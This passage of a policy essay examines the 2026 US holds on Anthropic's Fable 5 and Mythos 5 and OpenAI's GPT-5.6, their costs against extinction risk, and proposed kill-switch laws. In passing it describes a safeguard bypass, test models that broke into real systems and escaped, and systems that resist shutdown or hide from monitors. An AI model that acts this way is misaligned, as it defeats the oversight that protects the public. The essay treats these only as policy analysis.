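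Because the four inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result. People disagree most about the total risk, and a government can't settle that disagreement by designing a better restriction. If the total risk is 10 percent, the hold would remove 0.3 percentage points, which is more than any entry in the table requires, but at 0.1 percent it would remove only 0.003 points, which is less than any entry requires.

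If the extinction risk is 1 percent and the estimates of coverage and blocking are right, whether the hold is justified depends on how much of the risk it blocks is removed permanently. The hold blocks 0.15 percentage points while it lasts. With γ = 2 and growth as the only benefit, 30 percent of that reduction must be permanent to justify the full cost, and 10 percent to justify a third of it. If AI would also halve mortality, even a fully permanent reduction wouldn't justify the full cost, and about 36 percent must be permanent to justify a third of it. If defenders repair nothing during the three months and nobody improves the safeguards, none of the reduction is permanent and the hold isn't justified at either cost.

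## What the United States tried in 2026

In June and July 2026, the United States government held back AI models for the first time, restricting two companies' models for less than three weeks each. We can now compare the theory of short restrictions with what happened in practice, including who lost access, how that affected them, and whether anything was safer by the end.

### An order that asked for cooperation

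President Trump nearly issued an executive order on advanced AI in May, but pulled it over fears that it would hold back American companies. In October, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview by the British law firm Slaughter and May with American colleagues, reported that the version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the time the government had to examine a model before release from 90 days in the May version to 30.

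Much of the order deals with defending computers. It told agencies to protect their own systems within 30 days and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and distribute fixes. A hold is meant to give time for this work. The clearinghouse was due on July 2, but the White House launched it in mid-July. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in the next year's budget.

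The same briefing pointed out gaps in the voluntary review. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for choosing models might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

Mills reported that the disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) of the White House order was a victory for David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. The disclaimer protected companies less than it seemed to, because it limits only what its own section authorizes, and section 5 leaves agencies with every power that other laws already gave them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control.

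### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter banning foreign users, both inside the United States and abroad, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company would have to apply for individual licences, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Officials feared that a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards could help foreign militaries and intelligence services exploit weaknesses in software. The letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

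Researchers at Amazon produced the report that prompted the order. PBS News reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials that Friday and that the president agreed to act. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it risked losing business by speaking up, although it also builds its own models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, reportedly took Amazon's call.

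Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, even though the order was about foreigners. It kept selling its other models.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organizations and agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). His letter to the company, which Reuters saw and The Indian Express (2026) quoted, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future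 models.

Foreign organizations had less access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published two days after the controls ended, described the administration as still blocking allied countries from the most powerful models. The government no longer required a licence, so any remaining limits depended on an understanding between it and the company.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of partners

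OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners.

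The limit may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI wrote that it was acting at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. Fortune noted that the company contrasted its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic's. But Anthropic's models were under export control that week, and OpenAI had a strong reason to agree after seeing its rival lose its two best products. The Decoder also relayed a report that Lutnick had telephoned Altman even after OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials.

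OpenAI objected anyway, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the businesses and cyber defenders who needed them, as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The government had said it would support a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, after 13 days.

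CNBC's July 17 report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, relied on two unnamed people for its claim that the White House would keep choosing who gets new models early. A White House official denied giving approvals and said participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to "collaborate" with developers in selecting trusted partners, so officials were bound to have some say over the lists. The disagreement is over whether a company could add a customer that officials disliked, and no public document settles it.

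### A secret framework and a one-page accord

The White House announced on August 3 that its testing framework was finished, but did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret when CBS News reported on it on September 10.

Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that it covered the top closed models and exempted open-weight ones. The rationale is that open models are less capable than the best American models, and Washington does not want to burden them while Chinese developers are publishing theirs. But the exemption limits how long a review of a closed model can make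 a difference. If open models are four to nine months behind, an ability that led officials to hold back a closed model in June could appear in an unreviewed open model by the following spring.

Another leaked detail could matter more for extinction risk. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report with three sources, describes new models being kept in secure environments during the 30-day review, with limits on their use by the developer's own staff. If that is accurate, the framework would restrict internal use for a month. Neither of the summer's holds restricted it much, since the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. However, this is a second-hand summary of a classified document, and the scheme is still voluntary.

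The secrecy also divides the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies. Small developers whose models are exempt lose little by this today, but those with closed models can't prepare for a test they have never seen.

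On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes. Each company promised controls on its models during training as well as after release, including controls to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would check the company, and a board committee would review compliance. The accord came after a summer in which models under test had broken into real companies' systems. Unlike the June restrictions, it also covers models before any customer has access to them.

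It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

The accord was given deadlines on December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to the White House's list, published by CNA (2026), the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will monitor their models by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. As of early December, none of these deadlines had arrived and the accord had produced no audits to assess. Political Wire's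 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

### The case for acting first

The government's best argument is that on June 12 nobody could tell from one example how much more the reported bypass might unlock. The report came from a large and technically competent company. The model was three days old, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the bypass had unlocked everything, two weeks would have been too long to leave the model on sale during a careful analysis. A hosted model can be switched back on, so stopping access first and investigating afterwards risked a temporary loss to avoid a possibly lasting one.

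Anthropic says it, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found something within days of the release. On June 13, Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left the government by then, accused Anthropic of being reckless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

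The argument for speed justifies a few days better than it justifies 18 days. Once officials and Anthropic had the report, they could test whether the bypass gave anyone a new ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a test, in which several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable. The bypass report also contained one example of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce it, including one of Anthropic's own small, older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

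If this is right, the order did almost nothing about the danger that prompted it. A foreign intelligence service that lost Fable on June 12 could have obtained the same help from a Chinese model on June 13. In the coverage formula, b (the share of the danger that a restriction stops) would be close to zero for the reported bypass. It could be higher for abilities that only Mythos-class models have, but Anthropic found no sign that the bypass gave access to them.

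Anthropic ran this test on its own product while it was losing sales, so someone else needs to check the result. Officials had taken the opposite view, that the trick gave Fable abilities on par with those of Mythos, and they did not disclose the risks they were working through with the company. Their decision to lift the controls doesn't show which side was right. They might have lifted them because the danger had always been small or because Anthropic had fixed it.

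A third possibility is that the order served as leverage. By the end of the episode, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing.

### Whether the safeguards improved

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming, so even after access returned, those requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

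The 99 percent is the only published figure for anything that improved, and it measures how often one known trick works. It doesn't measure how many attacks would have followed from that trick, or how well the classifier handles undiscovered tricks. Anthropic, reporting on its own safeguards, also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre tried both the old and new versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Taken at face value, that judgment weakens the case for the order, since the government had found the old safeguards too dangerous to leave in place.

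Anthropic might have built the same classifier with Fable still on sale, as it does when it repairs other bypasses. An order that takes a product off the market presumably makes the repair more urgent, but nobody can tell from one case how much sooner the repair came.

The more lasting change may be an attempt to agree on how to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that measures how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. Officials had no such scale on June 12. With a scale, they could leave a model alone after a minor finding and act within hours on a severe one. But the companies drafting it would profit from lenient scores, and Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first of these measures.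 A government that relied on the scale would need its own people to do the scoring.

However, the episode may make other companies hesitate to tell the government about a flaw in a partner's model, particularly a model they sell themselves. Amazon reported a weakness, and within hours a major product became unavailable. Anthropic has promised to pass on significant findings quickly and has opened a program for outside researchers to report them, but its promise doesn't bind other companies.

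Even less is known about the effect of delaying GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the 13-day preview, and the only reported condition for a wider launch was that no concerns came up. Testing was a sensible use of the time, but outsiders would need to see the findings to conclude that the delay made the model safer.

### What the eighteen days cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what the suspension cost Anthropic or its customers, but the company's accounts suggest an upper limit on its lost sales of about $2.3 billion, its average revenue over 18 days in the second quarter. The real loss was surely a small part of that, because every other Anthropic model stayed on sale and the two suspended ones had been out for only three days. Revenue rose the following quarter, but that doesn't prove the order was harmless, since nobody knows what sales would have been without it.

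Customers could use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout, so the summer's first restriction slightly helped Anthropic's main competitor. Buyers lost even less from the restriction on Terra, the middle of the three GPT-5.6 versions that OpenAI released together. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so holding it back denied customers a discount on an ability they could already buy.

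But switching took work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice from an American law firm, affected companies had to find every tool and automated process that might send requests to the suspended models, redirect those requests, check whether foreign staff or contractors could still get through, and keep records in case officials asked. The list is plausible, though law firms earn fees from such work and have no reason to play it down.

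The order also cut off Mythos 5, which was available only to partners who used it to find and repair software flaws. This was the least visible interruption, but it may have been the most damaging. Most American partners waited two weeks to regain access, and foreign partners waited longer. They kept Anthropic's earlier models, which could do much of the same work. Still, for those two weeks the restriction slowed the finding and repair of flaws, which would have done the most to make a hold worthwhile.

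Even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would have outweighed these costs. As in earlier sections, the table values each percentage point of risk removed at $33 trillion, counting only the benefit to Americans, and uses the growth model with risk aversion γ = 2. The two rows from the growth model assume that the suspended models supplied a tenth of AI's benefits, which is a high estimate because close substitutes were on sale.

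| How the loss is counted | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's revenue for 18 days | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Ten times that revenue, for users' gains | 1 in 140,000 |
| Growth model, AI speeds up growth only | 1 in 115,000 |
| Growth model, AI also halves mortality | 1 in 32,000 |

If the total risk from AI is 1 percent, even in the strictest row the suspension needs to have removed only about one part in 320 of that risk, but the removal has to be permanent. The episode permanently removed one technique, which gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Any other lasting reduction in risk would have to come from the new promises, so a supporter of the order has to base the case on them.

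The table leaves out the damage to trust. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign governments and companies would conclude that they should not build their future on American AI. Slaughter and May now advises clients that depend on a single American provider for critical work to plan for losing that provider. If enough foreign governments and companies turned to Chinese models, the United States would have less influence over who uses advanced AI, and for what. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks made a related complaint after the GPT-5.6 request, warning that America would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Two weeks earlier, he had called Anthropic's release reckless. The two positions are compatible, but they show how hard it was even for the president's allies to say what the policy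 should be.

Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass, so a rule that one such bypass is enough for a recall would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a proper statute. The argument holds if officials apply the rule evenly. They could instead apply it only to models with exceptional cyber abilities. That would leave most products alone, but it requires a published threshold for what counts as exceptional, and the existing threshold is classified.

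### How much this says about extinction

Nobody in the government claimed that the June restrictions would prevent human extinction. The tests under the June 2 order measure only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous in some other way could pass them. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from Biden's 2023 order, which dealt partly with AI safety, including whether a system follows human values, to Trump's, which concentrates on security against threats such as cyberattacks. The September accord adds controls for biological and chemical dangers, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

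The absence of a major disaster in the 18 days that followed is also almost no evidence about whether the restriction worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyber misuse of frontier models has a 5 percent chance of causing a major disaster in any year, and that a restriction halves this. The chance of 18 days without a disaster would be 99.88 percent with the restriction and 99.75 percent without it.

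The episode also does not show that access control must fail. Officials acted on a thin report about an ability that other models shared. A restriction might do much better if the model had no near equal and defenders could use the delay to fix the problem. The same order would have looked very different if the bypass had exposed a full set of biological abilities that existed nowhere else.

The summer of 2026 showed that a government can, by letter, get a model with users worldwide shut off within hours. That would be very valuable in a real emergency. It worked because a single company held the weights on servers it controlled and chose to comply at once, so it would not have worked on a model that had escaped its developer's control.

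The department meant to restrict foreigners' access, but its order also restricted Americans' access because nobody had built a way to tell the two groups apart. A government that expects to restrict access by nationality again could have companies build identity checks for their most capable models now, so that most users would keep their access next time. The checks would cost money and reduce users' privacy even when no restriction was in force.

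Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The government could publish the results of an independent team's attempts to break a model's safeguards before and after a hold. The Treasury's clearinghouse could count the serious flaws that defenders repaired while attackers were still waiting for access, which nobody appears to have done in June. That count would come closest to measuring the permanent share of the reduction, on which the case for a three-month hold depends.

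## What dangers government control adds, and how law could limit them

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led to a model being shut down worldwide within hours. The same power could let a government keep the best models for itself, punish a company it dislikes or act on a mistake. Most of these harms are ordinary, like lost sales, and a large enough cut in extinction risk would outweigh them. But a permanent seizure of power would be an existential harm, because it could destroy humanity's prospects even if humanity survived.

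### Why anyone would want the state to decide

A company that risks everyone's lives bears almost none of the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model earns its developer $1 billion and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding that chance is worth $1,000 to each person, or about $330 billion to all Americans. If the company has 10,000 owners and employees, their share of that loss is $10 million, so they profit greatly from a release that is terrible for the country. A government has a reason to count the whole $330 billion, though it may ignore the loss to the other 96 percent of humanity.

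Supporters also want fewer people to be able to cause a disaster. The online essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that every additional project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) is another chance for a reckless release or a malicious owner. If each project carries a 0.2 percent chance of disaster, the total is about 2 percent with ten projects and 0.6 percent with three. The essay adds that company leaders have incentives to put speed before caution, while governments are usually more patient.

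The essay leaves open whether government control would help overall, because control could also turn a race between companies into a race between hostile states. In the example, the benefit disappears if the race between states makes each remaining project a little over three times as dangerous. According to the essay, governments have had mixed success controlling earlier technologies, greatly slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, slowing missile technology somewhat, and failing to contain cryptography.

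Restricting customers reduces the number of people who can misuse the strongest models, but not the number of projects. Only the part of this argument about malicious use therefore supports restricting customers.

### When the state keeps the best models

Whoever controls access can use the strongest models while everyone else waits. The June order lets the government see a model up to 30 days before other partners, which is probably too short to gain lasting power. But if regulators held back several generations of advances like Mythos, "the few with access would acquire great power," according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. A government with that access could find weaknesses in the computers of its opponents, the press and the courts, which would have no comparable models to defend themselves with.

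Rulers have also always needed other people's help. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep working, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check. The models of 2026 can't police a city or run a ministry, but this argument concerns the later systems that supporters of control expect. The essay on general intelligence warns that someone who seized one of only a few such systems might be difficult or impossible to dislodge.

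The three-month hold in the earlier example cut extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points. If a system of such holds raised the chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount, about 1 in 3,300, a person who thought tyranny as bad as extinction would see no gain. Someone who counts only people alive today would probably judge tyranny less bad, since most of them would survive it. If they judged it half as bad, the added chance of tyranny would have to be twice as large to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured this added chance, but it must be far smaller for one hold than for a permanent power to withhold every new model.

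Supporters of government control can reply that companies are no safer, since a developer's own staff use a model before anyone else does and voters can't remove a chief executive. This is a good reason for the state to monitor the companies, but it doesn't justify taking them over. As long as private companies hold the weights and the government can inspect them, each can expose what the other is doing. State ownership would remove this check, while a temporary hold on a private company's model would mostly preserve it.

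A law could reduce the danger by allowing officials to use a withheld model only to test it and to repair defenses. The bills before Congress do much less to limit the government's own use. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers only operators that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a system that the government built for itself.

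### Favors, threats and pressure on speech

No statute sets out when the American government may take a model off the market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the executive therefore doesn't have to meet a threshold, apply criteria or give public reasons, which leaves a company nothing to challenge in court. A president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it seemed "too woke".

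The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government will probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato thinks such threats could force companies into agreements that are voluntary only in name. It also points to reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The agency also intends to treat ideological bias in AI models as a deceptive practice, so a company with a safety problem may feel pressure to change what its model says about politics.

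Cato probably overstates how helpless companies are. Anthropic sued after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, as RUSI notes, and courts ruled against the encryption controls of the 1990s. But the encryption cases took years and the June order lasted 18 days, so even a company with a winning case might have had no remedy in time.

It is hard to tell whether favoritism played any part in the June order. The order came soon after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the timing suggested a grudge. The Economist thought the later limits on OpenAI's model eased that fear. They may have, but a rule that doesn't require officials to be fair still leaves later officials free to play favorites.

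Large companies can also benefit from official discretion. According to Stan, the groups that asked the White House to publish its testing framework argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. RUSI adds that a place among the government's trusted partners can help a company win contracts and keep rivals out. This arrangement also makes each company bargain alone, so one already in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse.

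The usual defense of discretion is that fixed rules go out of date. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI under uncertainty, give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading reasoning model. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure but requires officials to update its definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act's threshold starts at 10^26 computing operations, and officials can only raise it. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

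Favoritism and capture mostly cause ordinary harms: worse products win, companies keep quiet and customers pay more. But both would contribute to an existential danger if a government used them to bring every company with a strong model under its influence.

### Whether officials can judge a model

The Economist would have elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and then stand back. It considers evaluation a technical problem that private companies know more about than governments do. It would follow the example of the finance and electricity industries, where industry bodies supervise companies and the government supervises the industry bodies.

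Weak testing holds back safe models and loses their economic benefits, even if nobody abuses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 new model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, officials would hold back 8 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. Better testers who wrongly flagged only 1 percent of safe models would hold back about 10 of them. In both cases, 2 dangerous models would pass. Without the test, all 10 dangerous models would have gone on sale, so the test adds danger only if people trust a model more than they should because it passed.

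An industry body might have the skill that officials lack, but its members gain from lenient tests, while the harm of extinction would fall on everyone. To get the expertise without the conflict of interest, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations" that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. An organization would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

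### When AI becomes a security matter

In security studies, "securitisation" means that officials present an issue as an existential threat, so urgent that a small group may take exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. RUSI thinks this is happening to AI. Officials call models "capabilities", and the British and American testing institutes have moved from "safety" towards "security". A few people, mostly in Silicon Valley and Washington, then decide who may use a model, using standards that nobody else can see.

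People in other countries have the least say, and some are trying to depend less on American models. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI also worries that attention to the most advanced closed models will distract from basic defenses, such as better login systems and training against phishing. Neglecting these defenses would make it easier to carry out the cyberattacks officials fear.

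This criticism applies to the claim that AI should be restricted because it might cause extinction, but that doesn't make the claim false. RUSI itself accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials. Some secrecy is also sensible, since publishing the exact questions in a test of hacking skill could help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass the test.

Officials can keep test questions secret and still publish who decides, by what standard and how to object. RUSI points to Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which publicly define the AI Office's testing powers. Less public debate is an ordinary drawback of secrecy, but it becomes more serious if the secrecy also keeps legislators and judges from noticing that the government is using withheld models to gain power.

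### Four American proposals and a European law

Article 93 of the AI Act, which is already in force, allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The American proposals would all give somebody a comparable power, but on very different terms.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Proof | Appeal | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of harm to over 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evidence that satisfies the judge | Court hearing | None reported |
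| FRONTIER Act | The same scale of harm, "present or impending" | Commerce secretary | Written finding | Federal court | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Homeland security secretary | Secretary's own determination | Petition to the secretary, then federal appeals court | None |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | Federal government | Developer may have to show reasonable precautions | Federal court | None reported |
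| EU AI Act | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Documents and evaluations | EU courts | None fixed |

Anthropic's draft gives a company the most protection. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a danger must report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. No other agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, so the draft would probably have ruled out the June order. The News International points out that the law would regulate the company that wrote these terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

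Anthropic suggested a looser test in an October letter to California's governor. It wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk", with no mention of the risk being imminent, CNA reported. It opposed "kill switches" for whole models and preferred disabling a single AI agent or cutting off a particular customer. That would disrupt other users much less, but it wouldn't help if every copy of the model had the same fault.

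Going to a judge first takes time that an emergency might not allow. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the act lets the commerce secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could address the dangers that restrictions on customers miss. The time limits in the table come from a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. It also lists fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for willful violations. An expiry date forces officials to justify an order again, though one provisional order and four full-length final orders would together last 405 days.

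Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary must consult two other officials but can issue an order without anyone else's approval. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Since the order has no expiry date, a company that loses there depends on the secretary to lift it.

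*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself requires that an incident has already occurred. An incident can be at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from behavior that nobody intended. It can also be a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one gets hurt. The criterion about unintended goals is broad enough that it might cover an ordinary malfunction, which would bring back the discretion that Cato objects to. The bill does at least require the order to be proportionate to the incident.

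It is unclear whether this bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes "structured testing" and covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument would not satisfy the separate requirement that the company offer the system to others.

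The Senate draft, by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, begins with a general duty for developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws. Much depends on what "reasonable" and "unsafe" would mean, and the senators haven't published a text.

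None of the four was law in early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* in late September that the senators might not introduce a bill before the election. The senators had made no progress by late October. Anthropic's proposal was still a privately circulated draft when reporters described it in October. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on January 3.

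The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it too was still in committee. Lori Trahan, its Democratic author, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, a form of internal use that could become dangerous. By November 29 she had published a summary but no new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

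Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

### A danger that is neither imminent nor proven

Suppose a new model has a small chance of causing extinction about ten years after its release, perhaps because companies will use it to train successors that nobody can control. Half the experts who have studied it put the chance at 1 in 500, and the other half put it at zero. If both groups are equally credible, the average is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then 330,000 American lives, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each, or about $1.7 trillion if the government discounts the future at a high rate of 7 percent a year.

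This is thousands of times the harm that Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act treat as catastrophic. But neither would let anyone stop the model in an emergency proceeding, because a danger ten years away isn't imminent. Anthropic's wording for California might cover it if a judge accepted that a disputed 1 in 1,000 chance was serious.

The FRONTIER Act has a second, slower test that comes closer to covering this case. Auditors must assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering both its probability and size. A model whose benefits to Americans were worth $500 billion would fail that test against a $1.7 trillion loss. But the Act counts only risks that are "foreseeable and material" and that arise from "a single incident". Its definitions don't specify how likely a material risk must be, and a gradual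 loss of control over many years might not count as one incident. An auditor could recommend changes, but the emergency power to suspend the model would still require imminent danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not let officials act on a forecast. They could act if the model later hid its actions from monitors, which would be early enough if that warning came well before the disaster. But officials could miss the warning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the FRONTIER Act, points out that developers can stop a model's escape attempts by making it safer or by teaching it to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see fewer incidents either way.

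The Senate's duty of care might cover the case, because it could require a developer to show, before any harm occurred, what it had done about a remote danger. The European power covers it most easily, because Article 93 does not require the harm to be imminent. But the Commission can remove a model only from the European market, and a developer in California could keep using it to build the next one.

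Officials with unlimited discretion could also stop the model, as they stopped Fable 5 on thin evidence in June. If a law lets officials act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, they can claim that almost any model poses such a chance, and nobody could prove them wrong. Making it easier for a government to act on uncertain extinction risks therefore also makes the law easier to abuse.

Requiring stronger evidence for longer restrictions would ease this conflict. With risk aversion γ = 2, even on the strictest calculation, the 18-day suspension had to cut extinction risk by only 1 in 32,000 to be justified, while a year without AI had to cut it by 0.18 to 0.64 percentage points. A law could therefore permit a brief hold on modest evidence but require much stronger evidence for each renewal. Without the stricter test for renewals, a series of brief holds could add up to a ban.

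Congress could also base the trigger on what testers find a model can do, since they can't check the probability of a distant disaster. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed partly works this way. Its criteria, as Crowell & Moring describe them, include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the model down. Such a test could catch the hard case before any harm occurred. But models in 2026 have already broken into secured systems, so a low threshold would cover products that millions of people use safely.

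### Preparing first and restricting later

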